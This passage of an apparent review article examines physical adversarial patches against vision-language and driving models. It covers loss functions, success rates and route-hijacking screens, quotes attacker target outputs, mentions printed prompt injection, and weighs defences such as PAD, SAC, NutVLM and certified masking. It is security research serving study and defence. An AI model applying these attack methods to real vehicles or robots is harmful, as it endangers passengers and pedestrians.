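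The ten scenes show that a printed patch can sometimes fool a large general model that the attacker can't inspect, but they provide little evidence of how a patch would affect a car on the road. Guo and colleagues don't report the print size, the camera distance or the number of photographs per scene, and a single successful photograph is much easier to get than a sequence of successful frames.

### The spatial-spectral attack

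Liu, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, tested printed patches on more photographs and also limited the noise to 16 steps. Their limit is easier to meet in print because it applies to the ordinary picture the patch starts from, such as a dog, instead of the wall behind it. The picture and the noise are printed together, so the print doesn't have to match the wall pixel by pixel.

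The attack minimises a sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{spatial} + L_{spectral} + L_{transform}$$

*L_spatial* and *L_spectral* make the patch harder to notice. *L_spatial* rewards mutual information between the patch and the same-sized areas around it, meaning that the pixel values in one area help to predict those in the other. *L_spectral* compares the patch with the image by frequency, from broad areas of colour to fine texture. It keeps the patch's frequencies close to those of the region it covers and makes the patch and the whole image lose similar information when compressed.

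The third loss makes the model give the answer that the attacker wants:

$$L_{transform} = 2 - \cos\left(g(f(v')), g(y')\right) - \cos\left(g(f(T(v'))), g(y')\right)$$

Here *v′* is the image with the patch, *f* is the model's answer, *y′* is the answer the attacker wants, *g* turns text into a vector, and *T* is a random transformation. If the similarity to the wanted answer is 0.9 for the untransformed image and 0.6 for the transformed one, the loss is 2 − 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.5. To minimise the loss, the patch has to work both with and without the transformation.

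Liu and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 30 degrees, changed its size by up to 15%, bent it as if it were on fabric, and varied the lighting. They also moved the background separately from the patch, which neither the CARLA studies nor PhysPatch describes. This size range is narrow for road use, though. For a patch first photographed at 10 m, it covers distances from about 9 to 12 m.

The attack needed no access to the models' weights and was allowed up to 10,000 queries. The physical test used 100 photographs of printed patches. The table gives the percentage of model answers that exactly matched the attacker's target, for this test and for a digital test on COCO photographs.

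| Model | "I don't know", digital | "I don't know", printed | "I want to destroy the whole world together", digital | Same answer, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 82.9 | 71.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 82.9 | 69.9 |
| Flamingo | 84.7 | 71.5 | 78.0 | 71.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 86.6 | 73.1 | 82.3 | 70.7 |

The printed patches did 7 to 14 points worse than the digital ones. Different images may explain part of that gap, since the digital test used COCO photographs and the printed patches appeared in scenes such as a desk with a computer. A control patch matters less here than in most studies, because an ordinary picture, such as one of a dog, is very unlikely to make a model say it wants to destroy the world.

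These success rates are much higher than PhysPatch's, but the attack had several advantages. Liu and colleagues optimised the patches using answers from the models under attack, whereas Guo and colleagues used only public encoders. The models were older and smaller than GPT-4o, and a patch on a desk can fill far more of the image than a poster across the road. Liu and colleagues don't report how far the camera was from the patches, or how many different scenes the 100 photographs show.

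### Other tests outside the image file

The other recent tests with real objects are less closely related to driving. Two of them used robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which are multimodal models that output movements. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), a robot had to pick up a toy bee, and a printed patch on the wall was meant to make it pick up a watch instead. The researchers included perspective changes and a colour calibration in the optimisation. Their patch worked in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an older method. This shows that a printed patch can redirect a robot to a chosen object, but it doesn't establish that the new method is better, because two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

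*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a patch that made a real robot fail every task the researchers tried, although they had no access to its model. Making a robot fail is easier than making it pick up a particular wrong object. The researchers found that physical attacks worked less well than simulated ones, partly because a real robot smooths its movements and can absorb some wrong decisions.

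Some attacks don't use coloured ink. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes thermal-camera patches that made CLIP label people as zebras and giraffes. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) describes a test where a triangle of light was shone onto objects and a model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink. Outdoors, such a light would have to be bright enough to be visible in sunlight.

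Printed words avoid most of the problems in this section. The attack in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses printed instructions and needs no access to the model. Black letters on white paper don't depend on accurate colours and remain readable in a wide range of light, but they still have to be large enough. At 30 m, a whole word on the one-metre panel would have to fit into about 6 pixels of the image that Dolphins processes, too few to make even a short word readable.

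## Does fooling the model make the car unsafe?

A wrong sentence does no harm until a car acts on it. Suppose a patch on a bus shelter makes a driving model overlook a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The car hits the pedestrian only if the mistake changes the recommended action, lasts until it is too late to brake, and reaches the controls, and if nothing else in the car steps in. The chance of a collision is the product of four probabilities:

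$$P(\text{collision}) = p_{action} \cdot p_{lasts} \cdot p_{control} \cdot p_{unchecked}$$

Each of the four probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. If the first three were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 (invented values), and a separate emergency brake failed to react in 5% of such cases, the chance of a collision would be about 2.5%. Without a separate brake, it would be about 50%. An attack success rate for unsafe advice gives only the first of the four probabilities.

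### From an overlooked pedestrian to bad advice

A model's scene description can include a pedestrian even when its recommended action is to drive on. In their comparative study, Fernandez and colleagues searched each scene description for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing", and recorded the recommended action separately. The table gives percentages of frames in the crosswalk scene.

| Model | Mentions a pedestrian, no patch | Mentions a pedestrian, with patch | Unsafe advice, with patch | Both, at least |
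|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 92.3 | 21.2 | 73.1 | 0 |
| OmniDrive | 89.7 | 34.8 | 71.8 | 6.6 |
| LeapVAD | 94.6 | 48.2 | 68.4 | 16.6 |

The last column comes from adding the two rates. LeapVAD's 48.2% and 68.4% add up to 116.6%, so in at least 16.6% of frames the model mentioned a pedestrian and still gave the unsafe advice. By the same calculation, the models in the highway test mentioned the barrier and still advised turning towards it in at least 27% to 34% of frames. A keyword search also counts "no pedestrian is crossing" as a mention, so the true overlap could be smaller. Even so, a correct description doesn't seem to lead reliably to a safe action.

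### How long does the bad advice last?

The bus shelter patch comes into view at 30 metres, a distance a car travelling at 30 km/h covers in 3.6 seconds. Fernandez and colleagues sampled a frame every half second and measured the longest unbroken run of unsafe advice in each approach. These runs averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, depending on the model and scene, or 2.6 to 3.4 seconds from the first frame to the last.

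Whether this is long enough depends on when the car has to brake. A car that waits *t* seconds for an answer and then brakes at *a* metres per second squared needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Dolphins takes 1.34 seconds per answer. If the car then brakes firmly, at 6 m/s², it travels 11.2 metres before the answer arrives and 5.8 metres while braking, 17 metres in all.

| Distance to the crosswalk | Time left at 30 km/h | Significance |
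|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 3.6 s | The patch comes into view |
| 17 m | 2.0 s | Last frame on which Dolphins could base a stop |
| 10 m | 1.2 s | The study's "critical decision point" |
| 5.8 m | 0.7 s | Last point at which the brakes can stop the car |

The patch therefore has to work only between about 30 and 17 metres, which the car covers in 1.6 seconds, and the reported runs last longer than that. Ten metres is too late to be the critical point for Dolphins, because the car would be past the crosswalk before the answer arrived. Dolphins also could not have answered every half second in a real car. If it handled one frame at a time, it would finish only two answers in 3.6 seconds, so an attacker would need two wrong answers rather than six or eight.

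The durations are less certain than the frame counts. On the highway, LeapVAD's longest run of successes averaged 7.8 frames. But the billboard is visible from 80 metres, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds, enough for about seven frames. Since only 81.7% of frames were successes, an average run of 7.8 requires at least 9.5 frames per approach, which would take 4.3 seconds and about 100 metres. Either the car was slower than stated or the sampling began before the billboard came into view.

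The experiments by Fernandez and colleagues appear to be open-loop, although they call them closed-loop. Their method extracts frames from each approach, feeds the sequence to the models and scores the answers. They do not report any steering commands, braking or collisions, so the models seem to have answered questions about a drive they did not control.

The difference could change the result in either direction. The attacks failed beyond 30 metres. Suppose Dolphins correctly outputs an instruction to brake at 35 metres. The car travels 11 metres before the instruction arrives, and gentle braking at 2 m/s² would stop it in another 17, with 6 or 7 metres to spare. But as the car slows, it enters the range in which the patch works, and the model's next output might be an instruction to accelerate again. A slower car also spends more time in that range.

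### What else is in a production car?

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls using different kinds of sensor "indispensable" and says cameras alone are not enough. Waymo's cars also carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A printed patch changes the colours in a scene but hardly changes its shape, so a pedestrian the camera model misses still reflects the laser.

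A different kind of sensor would be a stronger check than more cameras. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes black-and-white stripes that disrupt how vehicles estimate distance from camera images. An obstacle can then appear at the wrong distance, even if the car has correctly identified it.

Slow response is another obstacle to controlling a car directly with a large language model. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes an onboard computer that turns raw sensor data into driving commands in real time, and stresses predictable timing and low delay. A model that needs more than a second per answer could not do this on its own.

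Waymo's cars include a well-known multimodal model, Google's Gemini, as an assistant for passengers. It can adjust the music and cabin temperature and answer questions about the neighbourhood. Passengers can also ask it to pull over. According to *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (Gangwar, 2026), the assistant cannot control the car's movement or route and has no access to real-time driving data. A roadside poster therefore has no obvious way to affect the steering through it.

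Despite Gemini's limits, a multimodal model could still be used elsewhere in a car's driving software, and the effect of a patch would depend on what that model does. If the model plans the path, a wrong answer produces a wrong path. If it advises a faster planner, the planner can reject "accelerate" when the lidar detects a person ahead. If engineers use it only to label training data, the patch has no immediate effect on any car. Cars from makers that rely mainly on cameras have fewer independent ways to detect a mistake than Waymo's cars do.

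### Tests in which the model's output matters more

Four studies test something closer to driving than a model's scored answers. *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ADvLM, an early attack on driving models. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed with CAD. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced JackZebra, which tries to lead a car to the wrong destination. DERAIL, by Bouzidi and colleagues, attacks driving planners. The studies differ in what they alter and in whether the target contains a language model.

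| Test | What the attack changed | Target | Language model? | Result without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADvLM, simulator | Whole camera image | LMDrive | Yes | Vehicle-collision score 0.83, then 2.95 |
| ADvLM, real vehicle | Whole camera image | Dolphins | Yes | Left its path in 0 of 10 runs, then 7 of 10 |
| CAD, simulator | Whole camera image | LMDrive | Yes | Driving score 49.3, then 40.0 |
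| CAD, small robots | Printed patches | Dolphins and LLaMA | Yes | Completed 13 of 18 runs, then 2 of 18 |
| JackZebra, simulator | Screen on the car ahead | SimLingo | Yes | Led astray on 34 of 39 routes |
| JackZebra, simulator | Screen on the car ahead | TCP | No | Led astray on 34 of 39 routes |
| JackZebra, model car | Phone screen on the car ahead | TCP | No | Steered left and right as the patch changed |
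| DERAIL, recorded scenes | Patch pasted onto vehicles | DiffusionDrive | No | Collisions in 1.3% of scenes, then 13.6% |

The ADvLM attack needs access to the car's software because it adds noise to the image after the camera has taken it, so a poster could not reproduce the attack. The attackers optimise the noise over several frames and several wordings of the same instruction so that it still works when the frame or wording changes. In the outdoor test, the Dolphins model received the prompt "go straight" and sent commands to a small self-driving platform. The platform left its path in seven runs, and it gave a warning and braked within half a second in two of them but not in the other five.

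Both simulator tests used LMDrive, a driving model that takes lidar data as well as camera images. Noise in the camera images alone still made it drive worse, so adding a sensor doesn't provide an independent check if the same network combines all the inputs. In CAD's test, LMDrive drove poorly even without an attack, completing an average of 59% of each route. With an attack it completed 55%, a drop smaller than the variation between the unattacked runs.

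CAD is designed to make a mistake carry through the model's whole chain of reasoning. GPT-4o starts from a bad driving plan and works backwards, writing the false prediction and the false observation that would justify it. An optimiser then changes the image so that its CLIP vector moves towards the vector for that text. The loss also has a term that flips CLIP's judgement of whether the scene is safe, and another that moves the image's vector away from the original's.

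For the robot trials, the researchers used the same loss to make patches with no limit on colour, then printed them and put them on a stop sign and a parked robot vehicle. Dolphins chose a command such as "Keep going straight", and the language model LLaMA turned it into wheel speeds and steering angles. One robot drove past the stop sign, and another crashed straight into the parked vehicle. Of the tests in the table, these trials are the closest to the threat of a printed patch beside the road, because the patch was physical and a multimodal model's answers moved a real vehicle.

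The fall from 13 completed runs to 2 is too large to dismiss as chance, even though each robot repeated the same three routes. The cause is less clear. Wang and colleagues compared patched objects with unpatched ones but did not try a plain patch, which would also have covered part of the stop sign. The patches started at 12% of the image, about twelve times the share a PhysPatch patch covers. The robots carried radar, but the published control system goes from camera to Dolphins to LLaMA to wheels, with no separate brake. A collision on the track is therefore weak evidence of how a car with a separate brake would behave.

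### Steering a car from the car in front

JackZebra's patches appear on a screen on the back of a car that drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim. The attackers prepare one patch for each of five steering directions. During the drive, a rear camera tracks the victim's position and heading, and software switches to the patch that should steer the victim back to the attackers' route. No single patch has to work for the whole journey, because the attackers can correct the victim's course after each error.

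SimLingo contains a small multimodal model, InternVL2-1B, while TCP combines an image network with a much smaller planner and has no language model. The attack worked on the same number of routes for both, so the language model gave no visible protection. Against SimLingo, the attack succeeded on 12 of 13 routes with one intersection but only 10 of 13 with three, since each intersection gives the attacked car another chance to return to its own route.

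The physical test was narrower than the simulation. A model car followed another around two indoor tracks, with TCP running on a server and a phone as the screen. In the first setting, the "left" patch turned the wheels an average of 20.5 degrees left, and the "right" patch turned them 13.1 degrees right. The car was only instructed to go straight, so the experiment did not test whether the patches could send a physical car to the wrong destination.

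It is also hard to tell how much of the simulated result comes from the patches. When the patch changed, SimLingo's steering moved in the intended direction 73.3% of the time, but chance alone might give about half. A driving model may also tend to follow the vehicle ahead anyway. Runs with a blank screen would separate this tendency from the effect of the patches, but Sun and colleagues report none. In a separate test, the attack led the victim along the full length of one route in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. Heavy rain blurred the screen in two of the failures, and a reflection from the low sun changed its colours in the third.

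An attack can also cause harm without a collision by taking the passenger to the wrong place. In a comparison on selected routes, the hijacked car ran no red lights, committed two stop-sign violations, and braked hard less often than in normal driving. A safety check that looks only for imminent crashes would probably not have intervened. A check that compares the car's position with its planned route would be more likely to detect the diversion.

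### A safety score built on the same picture

DERAIL attacks planners that pick the highest-rated path and contain no language model. The attack uses full access to each planner to make an unsafe path score highest. DERAIL tests this on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, in which other road users do not react to the car. The test measures whether the chosen path would lead to a collision, but the car does not continue driving into new scenes.

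The patch counted as successful against DiffusionDrive far more often than it caused a collision. The car came dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of scenes, up from 4.9%.

Some of the planners already include something like a safety check. GTRS-Aug scores each path for collision risk and for whether it stays on the road, but its collision rate still more than tripled with the patch. Those scores come from the same image features that the patch disturbs, so they can fail along with the rest of the planner. Bouzidi and colleagues point out that none of the four planners applies a geometric safety filter after choosing a path. A production car with such a filter could reject some of the unsafe paths if the filter had reliable information about where other vehicles were.

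### Published attacks on cars people can buy

Most published attacks on traffic-sign recognition, the function that reads signs and shows them on the dashboard, have failed on real cars. This function is much simpler than a driving model, but its history suggests that laboratory results may not hold for commercial products. However, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions.

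Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks, including the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They made a version of each attack for each of two object detectors, then used these versions on real stop signs and 25 mph signs to try to make the cars miss them. Not every car could read both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car.

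In 28 of the 30 cases, the attack failed all three times. In the other two, both involving stop signs and the same car, it worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models. Poor reproduction of the attacks is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers' versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the detectors they were made for.

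The test was limited to cars driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. The estimate includes every car sold by the five brands from which they drew their four models, but a brand's other models may use different software.

Part of the resistance may come from memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it. The researchers showed a sign for as little as one second, hid it for a minute, and found that the car still responded as if it were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. To fake a sign, it has to succeed only once. If each of *n* moments were independent, with success probability *p*, the chances would be

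$$P_{hide} = p^n \qquad P_{fake} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 8, an attack would hide a real sign 6% of the time and create a false one almost always. A study that averaged over frames would report a 70% success rate for both.

Moments in a real approach are not independent, and the long runs that Fernandez and colleagues found suggest that failures cluster. In the extreme case, where the attack either works for the whole approach or not at all, both chances would be 70%. Memory also can't fully explain the differences between the four cars, since the car without memory resisted every attack and the car fooled by two of them had memory.

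A driving model that processes each frame independently lacks this protection. Adding memory would make it harder to hide a pedestrian the model has already detected, but a single mistake could also keep a false stop sign in memory.

### A false stop or a missed pedestrian?

A false stop is probably easier to cause than a missed pedestrian, and usually less harmful. One misread frame may be enough to cause it, and other sensors are less useful for catching the error. Lidar can detect a person-sized object on the crosswalk, but it can't easily tell a picture of a stop sign from a real one, because both are flat panels. An up-to-date map of known signs could distinguish them.

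The main danger of a false stop is that the car behind will hit the stopped car. If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the gap between them must be at least that speed multiplied by the second driver's reaction time. With the 2.5 seconds that Zhang and colleagues use as an average human reaction time, the gap must be 21 metres at 30 km/h and 59 metres at 85 km/h, and many drivers follow more closely. A sudden stop could therefore cause a serious crash on a highway but may only annoy people on a quiet street.

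A missed pedestrian leaves much less room for error. In the crosswalk example, the car can stop in time if it starts braking 5.8 metres away. It reaches the crosswalk at about 21 km/h if it starts braking at 3 metres, and at 30 km/h if it never brakes. Nobody else on the road can correct the mistake, except perhaps the pedestrian.

The harm also depends on how often each error occurs. A poster that makes one car in three brake for no reason affects traffic all day, whereas a patch that hides pedestrians does harm only when somebody is crossing. The published success rates don't show which is worse overall. PhysPatch tested for false signs and the CARLA crosswalk tests for missed pedestrians, with different models and definitions. The commercial cars were tested only with attempts to hide signs.

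### Attacks on public roads

A news search on 6 December 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone using an adversarial patch against a driving system on a public road. It returned research demonstrations, such as the striped patterns from Florida. The nearest case outside a laboratory was a car wrap that, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026), stopped surveillance cameras from recognising a Toyota as a car.

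One search is weak evidence that no attack has taken place. A car that brakes for no visible reason looks much the same whether the cause was a patch, a shadow or a software fault, and an attacker who uses a digital screen can remove the pattern within seconds. Investigators would have to replay the camera recording with the suspicious region covered to see whether the car's decision changed.

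## Which defences reduce the effect of a patch?

A defence has to reduce a patch's effect while the car is moving, without knowing where the patch is or whether there is one. Guo and colleagues ran PhysPatch's images through five published defences before giving them to six general models. The table gives the attack's success rates in per cent for four of the models.

| Defence | Llama-3.2-90B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | QVQ-Plus |
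|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 40.3 | 14.5 | 29.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 35.7 | 38.5 | 12.0 | 25.4 |
| JPEG compression | 33.6 | 33.9 | 11.8 | 24.3 |
| DISCO, a network that redraws the image | 31.4 | 35.2 | 11.4 | 24.1 |
| SAC | 32.1 | 33.3 | 10.3 | 23.6 |
| PAD | 12.2 | 16.8 | 7.6 | 10.8 |

On GPT-4o, PAD cut the success rate by 58%, and SAC, the next best defence, cut it by 17%. But the success rate counts only reports of the false stop sign, so a defence that blacked out every frame would reduce it to 0%. The table doesn't show how the defences affect ordinary driving. Guo and colleagues call the setting defence-aware, but they don't describe any patch optimised to get past a defence.

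### Blurring and compression

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. JPEG compression converts small blocks of the image into frequencies and rounds each one:

$$F_q = \mathrm{round}(F / Q)$$

With a step size *Q* of 16, a weak component of 5 becomes 0, while a strong one of 50 becomes 3 and is restored as 48. Both methods remove fine, faint patterns and leave broad shapes. PhysPatch probably still works against them because its patches contain recognisable parts of a sign, and because one of its training transformations already discards most high frequencies.

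These filters need little compute, but they can harm a driving model. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on Dolphins with a combined score for accuracy and answer quality. On clean driving videos, Dolphins scored 45.03 without a filter, 45.25 with median smoothing, 43.20 with JPEG and 38.15 with a stronger smoothing method that minimises total variation. JPEG also lowered the score at every attack level. Under the strongest version of CAD, an attack on the whole image, Dolphins scored 40.86 without a filter and 39.25 with JPEG.

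Random changes to the image may work better than a fixed filter. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports that, under attack, random changes raised the performance of ordinary models from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders. An attacker can prepare for this defence, though, by optimising the patch's average effect over the same changes, a method called expectation over transformation.

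### How SAC and PAD find a patch

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete* (SAC), trained a small network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. They trained it first on 55,000 images with noise patches of unrestricted colour, then on patches designed to fool it. Because the marked area can have holes and many patches are square, SAC also removes every square of a plausible size that differs from the marked area by less than a set tolerance.

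Suppose the network marks 8,000 pixels of a 100-by-100 patch and 500 pixels outside it. It is wrong about 2,500 pixels, equal to 25% of the patch's area. If the tolerance is 30%, the patch's true square is within it, so SAC is certain to remove the whole patch, along with some of its surroundings. If the network marks nothing, no square is within the tolerance and the guarantee doesn't apply. On COCO photographs with patches of this size, SAC raised a detector's mean average precision from 14.4 to 45.0. It left the detector's score on photographs without patches at 49.0.

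PAD needs no training on patches. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, look for two properties that a patch should have whatever it depicts. One is low mutual information with its surroundings, since the pixels of a wall don't help to predict those of a poster stuck on it. The other is a different compression history. PAD compresses the image again and measures how much each area changes, because an area pasted in from elsewhere usually changes by a different amount. It combines the two maps, keeps the highest fifth of the values, removes small isolated spots, and blacks out any object that mostly lies in what remains. (As published, the formula gives high values to areas that share a lot of information with their neighbours, which is the wrong way round, so the software presumably inverts that map.)

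This difference probably explains PAD's lead. In Jing and colleagues' tests, SAC located every patch that looked like its training data, but at most 1.33% of the patches for five of the six natural-looking designs. PAD located between 31% and 81% of the patches for each of the six. PhysPatch limits its patches to 16 brightness steps, so they look even less like full-strength noise.

PAD's advantage may shrink on a real road. PhysPatch's faint tint keeps most of the wall's texture, so mutual information should reveal little, and PAD may have relied mainly on compression. But a camera captures a printed patch and the wall in one photograph and compresses them together, and Jing and colleagues expect the compression cue to weaken for printed patches. PAD did perform well on photographs of printed patches made to attack object detectors, but those patches were not faint tints. Guo and colleagues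 tried no defence in their printed test.

The more serious concern for driving is that PAD may also remove real objects. On clean photographs of pedestrians, it changed three detectors' scores by less than half a point. But streets are full of objects designed to stand out from their surroundings, such as road signs. Guo and colleagues' test could not have shown whether PAD blacks out real stop signs, because they had removed every frame that contained one.

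### A defence built for driving models

NutVLM first decides what kind of attack it faces. A network tries to reproduce each block of the frame, and large errors suggest that something unusual is there. If the errors are concentrated in one area, NutVLM treats it as a patch and covers it in grey. If they are spread out, it assumes noise over the whole image and adds corrective words to the prompt. The decision depends on

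$$C_{enh} = C_{local}\,(1 - \tilde H)^{0.8}$$

where *C_local* is the share of the error in the largest connected area and *H̃* measures how evenly the error is spread, from 0 to 1. If one area holds 60% of the error and *H̃* is 0.5, the result is 0.34. If the largest area holds 5% and *H̃* is 0.95, it is 0.005. The threshold for a patch is 0.02.

Peng and colleagues tested the NutVLM defence by pasting patches of four strengths onto traffic signs and having GPT-4o-mini rate the answers of Dolphins, a driving model. Across the four patch strengths, NutVLM raised the average score from 51.7 to 56.4. The published averages, 52.48 without NutVLM and 56.31 with it, also include clean images.

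Removing patches probably doesn't explain all of this gain. At the weakest level, the defended model scored 58.82, higher than the 55.57 Dolphins scored on clean images without a defence, even though grey squares can't add information about a sign. The patches also did little damage, lowering the undefended score by less than 5 points even at full strength. On driving videos, NutVLM correctly classified the type of attack, or its absence, 71.89% of the time.

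### Asking a multimodal model to look for patches

*Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) uses multimodal models to detect patches. Its system divides an image into a grid, turns each cell into a CLIP vector and searches a database for known patches with similar vectors. It then shows a multimodal model the closest patches, with examples of attacked images, and asks whether the new image contains a patch.

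On 400 photographs, half of them with patches, Gemini 2.0 was right 58% of the time when it received only an instruction, little better than guessing, and 98% of the time when it also received the examples. On 873 real photographs of printed patches, the system's accuracy reached up to 97.93%, but every photograph contained a patch, so a system that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

False alarms could make such a detector unusable in a car. If it flagged 2% of clean frames and checked two frames a second, it would raise about 144 false alarms an hour. The detector also took 2.25 seconds per image with Gemini. With Dolphins' own delay added, the car in the crosswalk test would be at the crosswalk by the time the answer arrived. Kazoom and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a representative database and can miss a patch that blends into a noisy background. Both limitations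 would make a faint tint like PhysPatch's hard to detect.

### Training a more robust encoder

Adversarial training makes the model itself harder to fool, by attacking it during training and teaching it the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

The inner step finds the noise *δ*, within the budget *ε*, that does the most damage. The outer step adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce that damage. Every training step includes a small attack, so the method takes a lot of computation. When Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary detector this way, one pass through COCO took about 32 hours on ten graphics processors.

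Robust encoders also lose some accuracy on clean images. With FARE, the robust version of CLIP, captions of clean images scored about 10% lower than with ordinary CLIP. According to *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, robustness carries over to a multimodal model best when the encoder has had large-scale adversarial training on images and text together, and training on many images alone isn't enough. The noise used in training usually changes each pixel by only a few brightness steps, while an opaque poster can change a pixel by up to 255, so an encoder that resists the noise won't necessarily resist the poster.

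### Certified masking

The defences described so far may fail against a patch that nobody has tried. Certified masking can instead prove that no patch of a given size will change the model's output. It uses a set of masks large enough that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it sits. The standard algorithm is PatchCleanser, and *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses a version of it for sign classifiers.

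The software classifies the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it accepts that answer, because one of the masks covered the patch. If some answers differ from the majority, it takes each masked image that produced one and classifies it again with each possible second mask. It accepts a minority answer only if that answer stays the same with every second mask. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

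If the classifier labels the clean sign correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the result, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. The second round rejects any wrong answer caused by a patch, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. It keeps the correct answer produced when a first mask covers the patch, because the label then stays the same under every second mask.

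In principle, the same algorithm could protect a driving model that picks one action from a short list, but it would require a lot of computation. With 36 masks, Dolphins would need to produce 36 answers even when they all agreed, which would take 48 seconds if it produced them one at a time. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed for certification, but leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work.

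A mask large enough to cover a PhysPatch patch can also hide a pedestrian, and faster hardware would not solve this problem. The mask has to be at least 120 pixels wide and high, but a pedestrian 20 metres away is only about 70 pixels tall in a frame of 1600 by 900 pixels with a 90-degree field of view. Some masks would hide the pedestrian completely, and the model would then output advice to drive on, so the defence could not certify braking for that frame. A sign classifier avoids this problem because the sign usually fills most of the image. For a whole street, engineers might restrict the masks to advertising panels, but the guarantee would then cover only patches placed there.

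Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, extended masking to robots whose models output movements instead of labels. Two masked images rarely produce exactly the same movement, so they measure disagreement relative to what is normal for that pair of masks. A run's score is

$$S = \max_q \min_i \max_j z_{q,i,j}$$

where *z* is the disagreement at decision *q* between the movement under mask *i* and the movement after adding mask *j*. If *S* stays below a threshold set on attack-free runs, then at every decision some masked movement agreed with all its double-masked versions. The certificate shows that each movement is close to one the model would have chosen with the patch covered. That movement can still be wrong, so Lu and colleagues need a further assumption to guarantee that the robot completes its task.

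The patch must also stay within the assumed size throughout the run, which is difficult in driving because it appears larger as the car approaches. A one-metre panel facing the CARLA camera spans more than 120 pixels once the car is within 8 metres.

Other certificates apply to the encoder. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) adds random noise to the encoder's input and averages the resulting vectors, which limits how far an attack can turn the average vector. Such guarantees normally hold only up to a certain total change to the image, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. On a 224-by-224 image with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 4/255 gives a total of about 6. A patch that covers 1% of the image and changes each pixel there by 0.5 gives about 19, so a certificate would have to hold for a total change about three times as large. The survey *Adversarial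 Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certifying a whole multimodal model, including the text it writes, remains difficult.

### Agreement between models and sensors

Fernandez and colleagues combined the predictions of Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD and report that 58% to 64% of attacks still succeeded. They don't say how they combined the predictions, and their figures are inconsistent. They report reductions of 12.7, 8.3 and 15.2 percentage points, but subtracting these from the success rates of each model's own patch leaves 63.3%, 76.1% and 56.5%, and the last two fall outside the reported range.

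The rule for combining answers could matter more than the choice of models. The patch made for all three models fooled each of them in roughly two thirds of frames. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would fail in 73% of frames, more often than any single model. A rule that brakes if any model's answer is to brake would fail in 28%. The failure rate of this rule could rise to about 64% if the models tended to fail on the same frames. The rule would also make a false stop sign more effective, since the attacker would have to fool only one model.

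A separate lidar check should be more independent than a check by another camera model, at least when the driving model misses a pedestrian. A brief search found no study that tested a lidar check against patches aimed at driving models.

### Checks over time

Fernandez and colleagues also conclude that patches can overwhelm filters over time, because transferred patches succeeded in 64.7% to 79.4% of frames. They did not test a filter, and whether their conclusion holds depends on which filter a car uses. If a patch hid a pedestrian in 70% of frames, independently each time, a majority vote over five frames would miss the pedestrian 84% of the time, which supports their conclusion. But a filter that reports a pedestrian detected in any of the five frames would miss them only 17% of the time.

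Real errors cluster, so the memory filter would do worse than that. Slow models also give the filter few answers to use. Dolphins can finish only two answers between 30 metres and the crosswalk, and under the same assumption both would be wrong 49% of the time. However, a filter could start earlier. If the model detects the pedestrian at 35 metres, before the patch takes effect, the software could keep the pedestrian in memory until there is a reason to remove them. Researchers could first test both filters on the answers already recorded in CARLA, without running a new simulation.

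### What a sound test of a defence needs

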